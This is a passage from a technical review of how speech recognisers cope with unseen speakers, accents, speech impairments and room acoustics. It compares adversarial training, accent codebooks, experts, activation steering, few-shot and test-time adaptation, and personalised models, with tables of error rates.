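Meng and colleagues trained a recogniser on noisy speech from 87 people and tested it on different people. Adversarial training lowered the WER from 17.8% to 17.0% on real recordings and from 17.7% to 16.5% on simulated ones. They did not test seen speakers, so these results don't show whether the gap between seen and unseen speakers narrowed.

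Removing information about the speaker can also discard information that the recogniser needs. One person's "ship" can sound like another's "sheep", and the encoder needs information about the voice to tell them apart. Later layers can then do without it, but adversarial training too early in the network can prevent the encoder from adjusting for the speaker. Adversarial training can also remove information about words. In the earlier example of the volunteer who reads only sea stories, sailing vocabulary helps identify the reader, so the training pushes the encoder to remove it.

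Zhou and colleagues found that it helped to strengthen speaker information in the lower blocks before removing it higher up. They first trained the recogniser to make the speaker easier to identify at block 5, by adding the speaker loss instead of subtracting it, and then used adversarial training at block 9. The WER fell from 12.4% to 11.6%, matching their best result from combining i-vectors with adversarial training. Doing both at once brought no extra benefit. On LibriSpeech's harder test recordings, the two-stage method lowered the WER only from 4.9% to 4.7%.

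Other results raise doubts about whether hiding the speaker is what improves accuracy. In *To Reverse the Gradient or Not*, Adi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2018) compared adding and subtracting the speaker loss in otherwise identical recognisers for newspaper text read aloud. On one test set, the WER was 5.9% without a speaker loss, 5.7% to 5.9% with it added and 5.6% to 5.8% with it subtracted. On another, both methods were slightly worse than using no speaker loss. Adi and colleagues suggest that any extra constraint on the weights may have a similar small effect. Their recogniser trained without a speaker loss was already losing speaker information in its deeper layers.

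Speaker information can remain even when the classifier fails to identify the speaker. *Speaker-invariant Affective Representation Learning via Adversarial Training* (2019), a study of emotion recognition, notes that gradient reversal often leaves some of this information behind.

Adversarial training can help even less in large pre-trained encoders. Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* that ordinary fine-tuning for speech recognition already discards most speaker information by the last layer. They applied Zhou and colleagues' approach to several such encoders, using speech from 1,500 people, and compared the features of individual phonemes across groups of speakers.

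A speaker group's features for a phoneme might be centred in the wrong place, or centred correctly but widely scattered. Making voices look alike could correct the first problem but wouldn't necessarily reduce the scatter. Herron and colleagues found signs of both problems, and adversarial training improved neither. They concluded that scatter was probably the greater obstacle to equal accuracy.

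Parekh (2026), in *ACES*, tried removing accent information from a finished wav2vec 2.0 recogniser. Parekh found the eight directions in its third-layer features that best separated seven accents, then halved the features' component along them. The average WER rose from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the difference between the best and worst accents grew from 21.3 to 21.7 points. With 100 utterances per accent, such small changes may be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. Parekh's explanation that the same directions also help distinguish phonemes is plausible.

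### Separating speaker and content during pre-training

If an encoder learns to mix voice and content during pre-training, fine-tuning may come too late to separate them. Developers use disentangled pre-training to try to keep them apart from the start. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, describes methods such as AIPNet that combine adversarial training with reconstruction. Adversarial training pushes the model to remove information that a classifier could use to identify the speaker or accent. The model must also keep enough information to rebuild the original speech, which makes it less likely to discard the words along with the voice.

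Developers can also change what the encoder learns to predict. HuBERT groups short stretches of sound into clusters, hides parts of each recording and trains the encoder to predict which clusters the hidden parts belong to. If a man's and a child's "ee" fall into different clusters, the encoder has to keep track of the voice to predict correctly. *Improving Self-supervised Pre-training using Accent-Specific Codebooks* (Prabhu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier method that adjusts these prediction targets to a single accent. If the adjustment is wrong, the encoder learns the wrong sound.

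Ordinary pre-training helps a great deal with unfamiliar accents. Prabhu, Gupta and colleagues replaced a Conformer encoder with a HuBERT encoder pre-trained only on speech in the five seen accents. The WER fell from 23.7% to 17.1% on the nine unseen accents, and from 14.0% to 9.1% on the seen ones. Starting from a HuBERT encoder already pre-trained on LibriSpeech, and freezing the lower layers during fine-tuning, lowered the WER to 12.5% on unseen accents and 6.0% on seen ones. Part of the improvement may come from size, as the HuBERT recognisers had 74 to 104 million weights and the Conformer 43 million. Adding adversarial training to the best of these recognisers changed neither rate.

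### Accent codebooks

A recogniser can also have separate components for different accents and choose between them, instead of hiding the accent. The 2023 system of Prabhu and colleagues learns a codebook of 50 lists of numbers for each accent in the training data. At every encoder layer, the model computes a weighted average of the lists in the codebook for the speaker's accent, separately for each position, and adds it to that position's features.

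The system doesn't need an accent label for a new speaker. It starts transcriptions with all five codebooks and keeps the most probable partial transcripts, which takes about 16% longer than ordinary decoding. The table compares codebooks with the other methods on the same test, using 100 hours of transcribed speech. Every test speaker is unseen, and the gap is between seen and unseen accents.

| | Seen accents | Unseen accents | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
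|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformer | 14.0% | 23.7% | 9.7 points | 69% |
| Conformer with i-vectors | 14.1% | 23.6% | 9.5 points | 67% |
| Conformer with adversarial training | 14.0% | 23.4% | 9.4 points | 67% |
| Conformer with codebooks | 13.6% | 22.9% | 9.3 points | 68% |
| HuBERT encoder | 6.0% | 12.5% | 6.5 points | 108% |
| HuBERT encoder with adversarial training | 6.0% | 12.5% | 6.5 points | 108% |
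| HuBERT encoder with codebooks | 5.9% | 11.9% | 6.0 points | 102% |

Codebooks worked better than i-vectors and adversarial training, but they lowered the WER on unseen accents by less than a point. Pre-training lowered it by 11.2 points and narrowed the absolute gap between seen and unseen accents. The relative gap widened, because errors fell proportionally more on seen accents.

A codebook helps most when its accent resembles the speaker's. When Prabhu, Jyothi and colleagues forced the Conformer to use a single codebook, the WER for New Zealanders was 18.7% with the Australian codebook and 25.7% with the Canadian one. The codebook's contents seem to matter much less. Codebooks of random numbers that were never trained gave a WER of 22.95% on unseen accents, compared with 22.86% for trained codebooks. The rest of the network had apparently learned to treat each codebook as a label for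 an accent.

### Experts for accents and types of sound

A mixture of experts replaces the codebooks with small networks, and a router selects which of them to use. *Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) places five experts, one for each of the same five training accents, at each of three points in an encoder. The router averages the features over the whole utterance and selects two experts. At first, accent labels steer each utterance towards the matching expert. Training then continues without the labels, so that the router learns to select the experts that transcribe best.

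In the largest model, which was also trained on LibriSpeech, experts lowered the WER from 6.9% to 5.5% on seen accents and from 17.3% to 12.5% on unseen ones. The gap between seen and unseen accents narrowed from 10.4 to 7.0 percentage points. Training without labels helped most with unseen accents, lowering the WER from 14.2% to 12.5%.

The experts also made this model 14% larger than the one without them. Lee and colleagues therefore compared models of equal size, without the LibriSpeech training:

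| Transcribed speech | Model | Seen accents | Unseen accents | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | Without experts | 13.8% | 23.7% | 9.9 points |
| 100 hours | With experts | 12.7% | 22.3% | 9.6 points |
| 600 hours | Without experts | 3.5% | 9.5% | 6.0 points |
| 600 hours | With experts | 3.1% | 8.7% | 5.6 points |

Here the experts helped both groups but barely narrowed the gap.

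Bagat, Illina and Vincent (2025), in *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition*, added accent experts to a small Whisper model. Each expert was a low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a small trainable correction to frozen weights. They used L2-ARCTIC, in which four speakers from each of six language backgrounds read the same English sentences, and tested on unseen speakers and sentences. Averaging all six experts gave a WER of 11.8%, compared with 12.3% for the better of two versions with a single shared LoRA. Using only the expert for the speaker's own accent was worse, and a learned router did not help. When Bagat and colleagues left one accent out of training, the experts did no better on it than a single LoRA.

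Experts can also specialise in types of sound. Dahal, Guragain and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Phonetic Experts Based Low-Rank Adaptation of Conformer Models*, used one expert for vowels and five for kinds of consonant, such as stops and nasals. The idea is that different accents can change the same sound in similar ways, so what an expert learns from one accent may help with another. They left each L2-ARCTIC accent out of training in turn and tested on it. The average WER was 10.0% with the experts, 11.4% with a single LoRA and 17.9% with no adaptation.

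These figures need caution. They are lower than the 10.4% that Dahal and colleagues report for a test with all six accents in training, where their unadapted model scores 30.8%. The two tests evidently use different material. The paper describes keeping training and test sentences separate only for the six-accent test. If the sentences overlapped in the test behind these figures, the adapted recognisers could have learned them from speakers with different accents.

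It's also unclear whether the experts specialised by sound. The network that helps route speech to them identified the right category only 36% of the time on L2-ARCTIC, though the router also learns from the audio and uses two experts at once. A comparison with randomly assigned experts would show how much the categories matter.

### Steering features towards a standard accent

Activation steering changes the features of a finished recogniser while it runs. It needs no further training, but someone has to know the speaker's accent and have recordings of other people who share it. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, applied it to the 32-layer encoder of Qwen2-Audio. They paired recordings of the same sentences in a standard accent and a target accent. At a chosen layer, they averaged the features over time and across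 recordings for each group, then subtracted one average from the other:

d = average(standard) − average(accented)

To transcribe a new speaker, they scaled d to length 1 and added a multiple of it to the features h at every position:

h′ = h + α × d / |d|

Because the two groups read the same sentences, the difference reflects accent more than wording, though it can also include other differences between the speakers. Sun and colleagues computed d from 80% of the speakers with each accent and tested it on the remaining speakers, using different sentences.

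Shifting the features in layers 0 to 14 had little effect, while shifting them in layers 15 to 19 gave the most reliable improvement. Sun and colleagues suggest that the features there are not yet fixed, so later layers can still use the shift. Glazer and colleagues found that accent is easiest to identify at layer 22 of a Whisper encoder of the same depth, so the best layer for detecting an accent may not be the best one for correcting it.

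Steering in the last layers was unstable, probably because few layers remained to adjust to the change. Layer 31 feeds almost directly into the language model, which then receives features unlike those it was trained on. For non-native accents, steering there raised the error rate by about 4.0. This seems to be a fraction, given the description of severe degradation, so the increase would be 400 percentage points. The recogniser would have to insert many extra words to produce an increase that large.

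The table compares steering with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights on speech in the target accent.

| Accent | Training pairs for fine-tuning | Unchanged model | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish | 197 | 26.7% | 6.8% | 9.3% |
| South African | 44 | 29.9% | 4.4% | 27.1% |
| Canadian | 51 | 37.3% | 3.5% | 32.6% |
| Northern Irish | 49 | 36.3% | 6.6% | 31.6% |
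| Irish | 87 | 31.9% | 6.4% | 30.3% |
| Arabic | 802 | 18.1% | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| Hindi | 790 | 14.3% | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| Spanish | 796 | 15.3% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

Steering worked better than fine-tuning when there was little speech for fine-tuning, but worse when there were about 800 pairs. The improvements from steering are probably much larger than a new user would see, though. Sun and colleagues chose half the test utterances because the unchanged model had made errors on them. They also tried 128 settings (32 layers at four strengths each) on the test utterances, and they describe no separate recordings for choosing the best one. L2-ARCTIC has only four speakers per accent, so the Arabic, Hindi and Spanish results probably come from one test speaker each.

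The Canadian result is especially hard to attribute to accent. Half of those utterances had no errors to begin with, so an average WER of 37.3% implies roughly 75% on the other half, if the two halves were similar in length. A Canadian accent is unlikely to cause that many errors. The model may have been failing in some other way, such as looping, that almost any change to its features would have interrupted. Shifting the features by the same amount in a random direction would test this, but Sun and colleagues do not report this comparison.

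## Adapting to a new speaker from a few recordings

A recogniser can adapt to a new speaker by changing some of its weights based on their speech, or by keeping its weights fixed and taking transcribed recordings of the speaker as input along with each new utterance. Both methods give it information about how the person says particular words, which a speaker embedding does not provide.

### Adjusting a small number of weights

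Feature-space maximum likelihood linear regression (fMLLR), a method from the 1990s, changes the features before they reach the recogniser. For speaker s, each column x of features becomes

x′ = Aₛx + bₛ

If the matrix Aₛ is diagonal, fMLLR only scales and shifts each feature, as mean and variance normalisation does. Off-diagonal entries mix the features, so fMLLR can also partly imitate frequency warping. With 40 features per column, Aₛ has 1,600 entries and bₛ has 40, for a total of 1,640 numbers per speaker.

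The system chooses these numbers to make the speech as probable as possible given a draft transcript, much as vocal tract length normalisation chooses its warping factor. It calculates the probabilities with an older kind of recogniser that represents each speech sound by a set of bell curves. *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020), a survey, shows that moving the speaker's features towards these curves is mathematically equivalent to moving all the curves towards the speaker.

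Learning hidden unit contributions (LHUC) works inside the neural network. A hidden unit is one of the numbers that a layer computes, and it may respond to a particular pattern in the sound. LHUC multiplies each unit's output h by a factor specific to the speaker:

h′ = h × 2 / (1 + e⁻ʳ)

Adaptation changes only r. At r = 0 the factor is 1 and the network behaves as before. Changing r can lower the factor almost to 0 or raise it almost to 2, so some patterns count for less with this speaker and others for more. Swietojanski, Li and Renals (2016), in *Learning Hidden Unit Contributions for Unsupervised Acoustic Model Adaptation*, used networks with six hidden layers of 2,048 units, which gives 12,288 factors per speaker. Combining the outputs of different units with a full matrix in each layer would take about 25 million numbers per speaker.

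In LoRA, which some of the accent experts use, the correction to a weight matrix W is the product of two smaller matrices:

W′ = W + (α / k)UV

If W has m rows and n columns, U is m × k and V is k × n. The rank k is small, and α sets the strength of the correction. Training changes only U and V, which contain k(m + n) numbers. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix and a rank of 8, that is 32,768 numbers instead of 4.2 million. A large model has many such matrices, so a LoRA for one person can still contain millions of numbers.

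Husain, Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Beyond WER*, used LoRA to adapt Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio and language model with 3 billion weights, to English learners from three regions. With 9,000 training utterances per region, WER fell from 11.0% to 6.0% for India, from 13.2% to 7.4% for Indonesia and from 16.8% to 10.0% for Latin America. They kept the test utterances out of the training data but do not mention doing the same for the test speakers. Some of the improvement is probably a change in transcription style, because the reference transcripts include fillers such as "um", and the original model wrote 5 to 17% of these, compared with 76 to 86% after adaptation.

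### Overfitting on a few minutes of speech

A minute of speech at four words a second contains about 240 words, many of them repeats. If developers retrain millions of weights on that minute, the network can lower its training loss by memorising the phrases in it instead of learning how the person speaks. It then recognises the person's other speech less accurately.

One remedy is to keep the adapted model's output close to the original's. In Kullback-Leibler divergence (KLD) regularisation, training aims for a mixture of the correct answer and the original model's prediction:

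target = (1 − ρ) × correct answer + ρ × original prediction

If the original model gave the correct sound a probability of 0.4 and ρ is 0.25, the target is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85 instead of 1. The lower target makes training less likely to change the network drastically to fit a few recordings.

*Empirical Evaluation of Speaker Adaptation on DNN based Acoustic Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared these methods on ten people from Hubei province in China, using 5 to 300 utterances from each. The recogniser had been trained on 3,000 speakers of standard Mandarin, and before adaptation its CER ranged from 3.0% to 56.6% across the ten. For heavy accents, changing all the weights with KLD regularisation worked best. For slight accents, which only two of the ten speakers had, LHUC was the most reliable, and changing all the weights gave unstable results with or without KLD. When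 a recogniser is already accurate for a speaker, large changes can improve it only a little and are more likely to make it worse.

A method with few parameters can still overfit. Swietojanski and colleagues adapted a recogniser to people giving TED talks, using its own draft transcripts. With ten seconds of speech per person, fMLLR raised the WER from 15.0% to 16.1%, while LHUC, which has far more parameters, lowered it by at least half a point. One likely reason is that LHUC starts from the unchanged network and adjusts it in small steps, whereas fMLLR has to estimate a whole transform from the sounds in those ten seconds. With 30 seconds or more, fMLLR also lowered the WER. With the whole talk, the WER was 12.8% for LHUC, 12.9% for fMLLR and 11.8% for the two together.

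LHUC lowered the error rate for 89% of 200 test speakers in talks, meetings and telephone calls. It may help less with speakers who are already in the training data. In the Switchboard half of the telephone test, 36 of the 40 speakers also appear in the training data, and LHUC lowered the WER only from 15.2% to 14.7%. In the CallHome half, which comes from a different collection, the WER fell from 28.2% to 26.6%. Swietojanski and colleagues suggest that the overlap reduces the need for adaptation, but CallHome is also harder, so there were more errors to remove.

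Adaptation works better if the network is also trained with scaling factors for each training speaker. When Swietojanski and colleagues did this, adaptation lowered the WER on one set of talks from 22.0% to 18.0%, compared with 22.1% to 19.1% for LHUC on an ordinary network. The factors can also be reused. In recorded meetings, factors learned from a person in one meeting worked almost as well in that person's other meetings, with a WER of 25.4% instead of 25.3%.

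Both fMLLR and LHUC normally need a draft transcript before they can adapt to a speaker, which delays the final one. *Homogeneous Speaker Features for On-the-Fly Dysarthric and Elderly Speaker Adaptation* (2024) describes a second network that predicts the LHUC factors from the speech so far, so no draft is needed.

### Adapting without transcripts

Test-time adaptation changes the recogniser on the very speech it has to transcribe, usually one utterance at a time and without a correct transcript. Most versions reduce the entropy of the recogniser's output, a measure of its uncertainty:

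H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here the p's are the probabilities of the possible words or characters. Suppose someone says "egg", but the recogniser gives "leg" a probability of 0.6 and "egg" 0.4. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.67. If "leg" had 0.9 and "egg" 0.1, it would be only 0.33. Lowering the entropy therefore makes "leg" more probable. For "egg" to become the more probable word, both probabilities would first have to reach 0.5, where entropy is highest.

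With two candidates, let p be the probability of the leading one and z = log(p / (1 − p)). A training step of size μ on z alone gives

z ← z + μ × z × p(1 − p)

The added term has the same sign as z, so it pushes whichever word is ahead further ahead, even if that word is wrong. The push is strongest when p is about 0.82. If the model gives a wrong word a probability of 99%, the term barely changes that probability, but nothing in this calculation lowers it.

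The method can still correct errors because the recogniser uses the same weights for every word. If it has most of an utterance right, the changes that raise its confidence in those words may also suit the voice in general, and they can correct a doubtful word. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023) reports a similar effect in image recognition. Although the loss for each image favours the label already predicted, the model often became less confident in its wrong labels during long adaptation. When most of the words are wrong, as they may be for a very unfamiliar speaker, the shared changes can just as easily strengthen the errors.

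*Listen, Adapt, Better WER* (2022) applied entropy reduction to single utterances with a CTC recogniser. Its loss is the average entropy over encoder positions, leaving out those where a blank is most likely. For a model with a decoder, the calculation is harder because each piece of text depends on the pieces before it. Earlier methods wrote one transcript and made the model surer of each piece in it. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, show that this leaves out half of the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights. The full version is

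∇H = average over transcripts y of [H(y) ∇log p(y) + ∇H(y)]

where H(y) is the total entropy along transcript y. Following the gradient downwards, the first term shifts probability towards transcripts with less uncertainty, and the second reduces the uncertainty within each transcript. The older methods used only the second.

Huang and colleagues tested both versions on Whisper-base, one of the smallest Whisper models. For every utterance, they generated 16 candidate transcripts, adjusted only the weights that rescale each layer's features, and repeated this ten times. They then transcribed the utterance and restored the original weights. The table gives the WER on L2-ARCTIC, the collection of non-native English. For the last column, they generated the candidates with beam search, which keeps several promising partial transcripts at once.

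| First language | Unadapted | One transcript, second term only | Both terms, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 19.2% | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Mandarin | 22.7% | 19.7% | 18.8% |
| Hindi | 10.4% | 10.3% | 8.6% |
| Korean | 14.6% | 14.2% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 18.3% | 19.5% | 15.2% |
| Vietnamese | 30.9% | 30.5% | 27.2% |

The older version made the transcripts of Spanish speakers worse. The full version helped every group, though beam search without adaptation had already lowered the Spanish speakers' WER to 17.0%. The WER gap between the Vietnamese and Hindi speakers narrowed from 20.5 to 18.5 points but grew slightly in relative terms, because errors fell by 17% for the Hindi speakers and only 12% for the Vietnamese speakers.

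Another safeguard is to adapt only on confident predictions. In one LibriSpeech test in *SLM-TTA* (2025), ordinary entropy reduction lowered the WER from 5.83% to 5.23%, but further steps raised it to 5.49%. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the WER kept falling, to 4.99%. However, confident errors still pass the threshold, and the speech for which adaptation matters most may be discarded. *Advancing Test-Time Adaptation in Wild Acoustic Test Settings* (2023) found that before adaptation, predictions were uncertain at most of the positions containing speech in its difficult recordings.

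Selecting which recordings to learn from may add only a little to the benefit of adaptation. In *Leveraging Deep Neural Network Activation Entropy to Cope with Unseen Data*, Mitra and Franco (2017) adapted a recogniser to echoing rooms using transcripts it had produced itself. On simulated recordings, training on all of them cut the WER from 37.8% to 22.7%, while training on only the 4,000 that looked most reliable cut it to 21.5%. A matched reference model with correct transcripts reached 10.0%.

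### Transcribed examples in the input

A model with a language model as its decoder can adapt through in-context learning, with no change to its weights. The input contains several recordings of a person, each followed by its correct transcript, and then the recording to transcribe. The model computes

p(y | X, X₁, y₁, …, X₁₂, y₁₂)

instead of p(y | X), where each Xᵢ is an example recording and yᵢ its transcript.

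Roll and colleagues tried this with Phi-4-Multimodal on 36 people reading English sentences. Twelve examples, about 50 seconds of speech, lowered the average WER from 6.1% to 4.9%, a relative reduction of 19.7%. Most of the benefit came within the first 25 to 30 seconds.

| Collection | No examples | One example | Twelve examples | Relative change from none to twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-Arctic, mostly American speakers | 2.5% | 2.7% | 1.6% | −36.1% |
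| L2-ARCTIC, non-native speakers | 6.5% | 10.5% | 6.2% | −5.4% |
| Hispanic-English, first language Spanish | 12.7% | 9.5% | 9.3% | −27.2% |

The improvement varied widely between speakers. One Hispanic-English speaker's WER fell from 63.9% to 41.0%, while the average for the other six fell only from 4.2% to 4.0%, and one of them got worse. Without that one speaker, the improvement over all the collections is about 13%. In L2-ARCTIC, the WER for Mandarin speakers rose from 7.4% to 7.7%, which may be chance. The gap between CMU-Arctic and L2-ARCTIC widened from 4.0 to 4.6 points, so the examples helped most with speakers the model already transcribed well.

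Roll and colleagues suggest that a single example can reduce accuracy because the model first has to work out the unfamiliar format of the task. The effect of changing the prompt supports this explanation, since putting "Transcription:" before each example's text lowered the WER by up to 0.9 points in L2-ARCTIC and hardly changed it in CMU-Arctic.

Roll and colleagues also took the examples from a different person with the same language background, to test whether the model was learning a voice or an accent.

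| Number of examples | Same speaker | Different speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 4–6 | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| 7–9 | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| 10–12 | 4.5% | 4.3% |

One proposal is that the model adjusts first to the individual and then to the accent. The evidence for the first stage is thin, because the same speaker's recordings have a clear advantage in only one row of the results. In that row, the WER for Korean speakers was also erratic, at about 15% with four and five examples but 4.3% with six. The drop looks more like the effect of a few runaway transcripts than a change in what the model had learned about their voices.

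With ten or more examples, another person's recordings worked just as well, so most of the lasting benefit does not come from the individual voice. It may not come from the accent either, because the examples in each collection also share a sentence style, transcription conventions and similar recording conditions. Even for the American speakers in CMU-Arctic, whose accent Phi-4-Multimodal presumably already recognizes well, the error rate fell from 2.0% to 1.5%. Examples from speakers with a different accent reading the same kind of sentence would help to separate these explanations, but Roll and colleagues did not test them.

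Describing the speaker in words seems to help much less. When Roll and colleagues gave the model no examples but told it that the speaker was non-native, the WER fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points, even when the speaker was native. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested clinicians' ratings of people with dysarthria, such as "breathy voice" or "imprecise consonants". Voxtral-Small, fine-tuned to use this information, was as accurate with wrong ratings as with correct ones. Gemma-4-E2B did slightly better with correct ratings in two of the conditions.

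### Impaired speech

When illness or disability affects people's speech, it often differs the most from a recogniser's training data. They may speak very slowly, pause between words, or leave consonants unfinished, and two people with the same diagnosis can sound quite different. Until recently there was also little of this speech to train on. According to *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025), the largest suitable public collection in English from 2008 to 2023 had 22 hours of speech from 16 people.

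The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, has since recorded far more. Its 2025 challenge used about 415 hours from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a form of motor neurone disease), cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke. The organisers put 369 people in the training set, 55 in the development set and 100 in two test sets, with no overlap. They also removed test sentences that occur in the training data. On the final test set, an unadapted Whisper model had a WER of 17.8%, and the best of 22 teams reached 8.1%.

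The winning team more than halved the errors without any recordings of the test speakers by fine-tuning NVIDIA's Parakeet on the training speakers and averaging the weights of several versions. Nearly three quarters of the training speech came from people with Parkinson's disease, but the best system's average WER was lower for test speakers with ALS, at 5.1% compared with 9.6% for Parkinson's. WER also varied widely between individuals, with a standard deviation of 14 points among the Parkinson's speakers.

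The challenge did not test models on speakers from the training data. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) ran such a test in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, using a larger release of the same collection, for their entry to the second challenge. They fine-tuned Parakeet on most of the recordings but held back some from 300 of the training speakers, then tested it on these and on recordings from 124 new speakers. The table shows the CER before and after fine-tuning. "Known" means the speaker or the sentence is in the fine-tuning data.

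| | Known sentences, before | Known sentences, after | New sentences, before | New sentences, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known speakers | 13.87% | 1.45% | 9.32% | 5.02% |
| New speakers | 16.18% | 2.58% | 9.89% | 6.42% |

After fine-tuning, the error rate on new sentences was 1.4 points higher for new speakers than for known ones. The original model, which had trained on neither group's recordings from this collection, already had an error rate 0.6 points higher for the new speakers. Familiarity with the known speakers therefore accounts for about 0.8 points of the gap, and perhaps less, because the held-back recordings came from the same sessions as the training recordings. Familiarity with the sentences had a larger effect, since a test that reused training sentences would have put the error rate for new speakers at 2.6% instead of 6.4%.

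Nguyen and colleagues also grouped the new speakers by how badly an unadapted Whisper model transcribed them. Fine-tuning Parakeet on other people with impaired speech cut its CER on new sentences from 2.4% to 1.9% in the easiest group and from 51.9% to 30.6% in the hardest. This narrowed the gap between the groups considerably, but the model still got almost a third of the characters wrong for the hardest group.

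### Personalised recognisers

Google built a separate recogniser for each speaker with a speech impairment. Its Project Euphonia collected over a million recordings from more than a thousand such speakers. *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech* (Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan, 2024) compared these personalised models with shared ones trained on speech from 1,246 people in the same collection. Word error rates were measured on 1,134 short recordings.

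| | Small model, 140 million weights | Large model, 2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on disordered speech | 38.2% | 28.8% |
| Shared model | 26.4% | 17.5% |
| Personalised model | 11.3% | not tested |

Tobin and colleagues calculate that the large shared model closes 64% of the gap between its own starting point and the personalised model, but the personalised model is much smaller. A personalised version of the large model might well have done better than the smaller model's 11.3%, in which case the shared model closes less than 64% of the gap.

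Personalising the small model lowered WER by another 15 points, whereas being in the training data lowered CER by only about one point in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. The two figures use different measures and different people, but personalisation also works differently from inclusion in the training data. A shared model has to fit everyone in its training data with one set of weights, so one person's recordings have little influence. A personalised model can fit a single person's habits, even where doing so would make it less accurate for everyone else.

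Tobin and Tomanek (2021), in *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets*, measured how much speech is needed to adapt a model to one person. They started from a model trained on 162,000 hours of typical speech and fine-tuned five of its eight encoder layers separately for each of 195 people. They considered a WER of 15% or less good enough for controlling devices at home, because about 80% of Google Assistant commands worked at that level. The table shows the share of people who reached it.

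| Severity | No recordings | 10 phrases | 50 phrases | 250 phrases | All phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 45% | 78% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| Moderate | 10% | 32% | 60% | 81% | 94% |
| Severe | 10% | 8% | 27% | 47% | 69% |

Fifty phrases, less than four minutes of speech, were enough to reach the target for most people with a mild impairment. For people with a severe impairment, ten phrases did not help, and three in ten were still short of the target even with a median of about two hours of speech.

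Adapting the models on phrases read aloud also improved their recognition of spontaneous speech. Tobin and Tomanek recorded 15 of the participants talking about topics of their choice. Adapting on 10 phrases lowered error rates on this speech by an average of 17%, 50 phrases by 34%, 250 by 45% and the full set by 56%.

### What the recordings cost the user

Recording takes longer than the speech itself. Tobin and Tomanek cite an estimate that 1,500 phrases take four to seven hours to record but contain only about two hours of speech. The speaker has to start and stop each recording and move on to the next prompt, and many people with impaired speech also have difficulty using their hands. At the same pace, 50 phrases would take about 8 to 14 minutes and 250 would take 40 to 70 minutes.

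People whose speech the recogniser already handles well gain little from a short recording session. In CMU-Arctic, Roll and colleagues measured an improvement of about nine fewer errors per thousand words. In the Euphonia comparison, the personalised small model made about 270 fewer errors per thousand words than the original model and 150 fewer than the shared model. With a better shared model, recording is worthwhile for fewer people, and Tobin and colleagues think theirs may already be good enough for many people with milder impairments.

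The speakers with the most to gain from adaptation also have to do the most work. In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026), the researchers thank their one participant and the participant's family for "extraordinary patience". Better tools can reduce this work. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes a free toolkit from Project Euphonia with a phone app for recording phrases and ready-made code for fine-tuning a model on them.

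Test-time adaptation requires nothing from the user, but it relies on the recogniser's own output, which is least reliable for the people who need the most help. Prompted recordings avoid that problem because the correct text is known in advance, but they can go out of date. A disease such as ALS changes a person's speech over months, so the model may become less accurate and the person may need to record again when speaking has become harder.

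## Unfamiliar rooms, microphones and noise

Even someone whose voice is in the training data can be hard to recognise in a new kitchen. The sound that reaches the recogniser is

y = h * x + n

where x is the speech as it leaves the mouth, h is the response of the room and the microphone, and n is everything else that the microphone picks up. The star stands for convolution:

(h * x)(t) = h(0)x(t) + h(1)x(t − 1) + h(2)x(t − 2) + …

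Each term is a delayed and scaled copy of the speech. If a very short click sounded where the speaker is standing, the microphone would record h, which is the click followed by its fading reflections from the walls and worktops. Engineers call h the impulse response, and it changes whenever the speaker moves.

A microphone's own response usually fits inside one 25-millisecond window of the spectrogram. It raises or lowers each frequency band by a fixed amount, which mean normalisation removes by subtracting each band's average. A room's response lasts much longer. Reverberation time (RT60) is how long an echo takes to fall by 60 decibels (dB), to a millionth of its energy. If the RT60 is 0.6 seconds, the echo loses 1 dB every 10 milliseconds, or one spectrogram column. If the "t" in "put" is 20 dB weaker than the vowel before it, and the echo starts out as strong as the vowel, the echo stays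 above the level of the "t" for 200 milliseconds, longer than the consonant lasts. Mean normalisation can't remove the echo, because the echo depends on the sounds that came just before.

Noise adds energy to the signal. It raises the log energy by only 0.04 dB where the speech is 20 dB above the noise, but by 10.4 dB where the speech is 10 dB below it. Loud vowels therefore keep their shape, while noise fills in the quiet consonants and the gaps between words.

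### From close up to across the room

For *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) recorded 15 people reading sentences in an echo-free chamber, then simulated how the recordings would sound in 14 furnished rooms with background noise. The same people appear in every condition, so differences between voices cannot explain differences in accuracy between conditions. The table gives the WER of 15 leading recognisers.

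| Condition | Average | Lowest to highest | Average, speaker moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close up, no echo or noise | 4.4% | 3.8–5.4% | – |
| In a room, speech at least 14 dB above the noise | 10.1% | 6.7–15.1% | 11.5% |
| In a room, speech 8 to 12 dB above | 20.5% | 13.9–29.5% | 23.2% |
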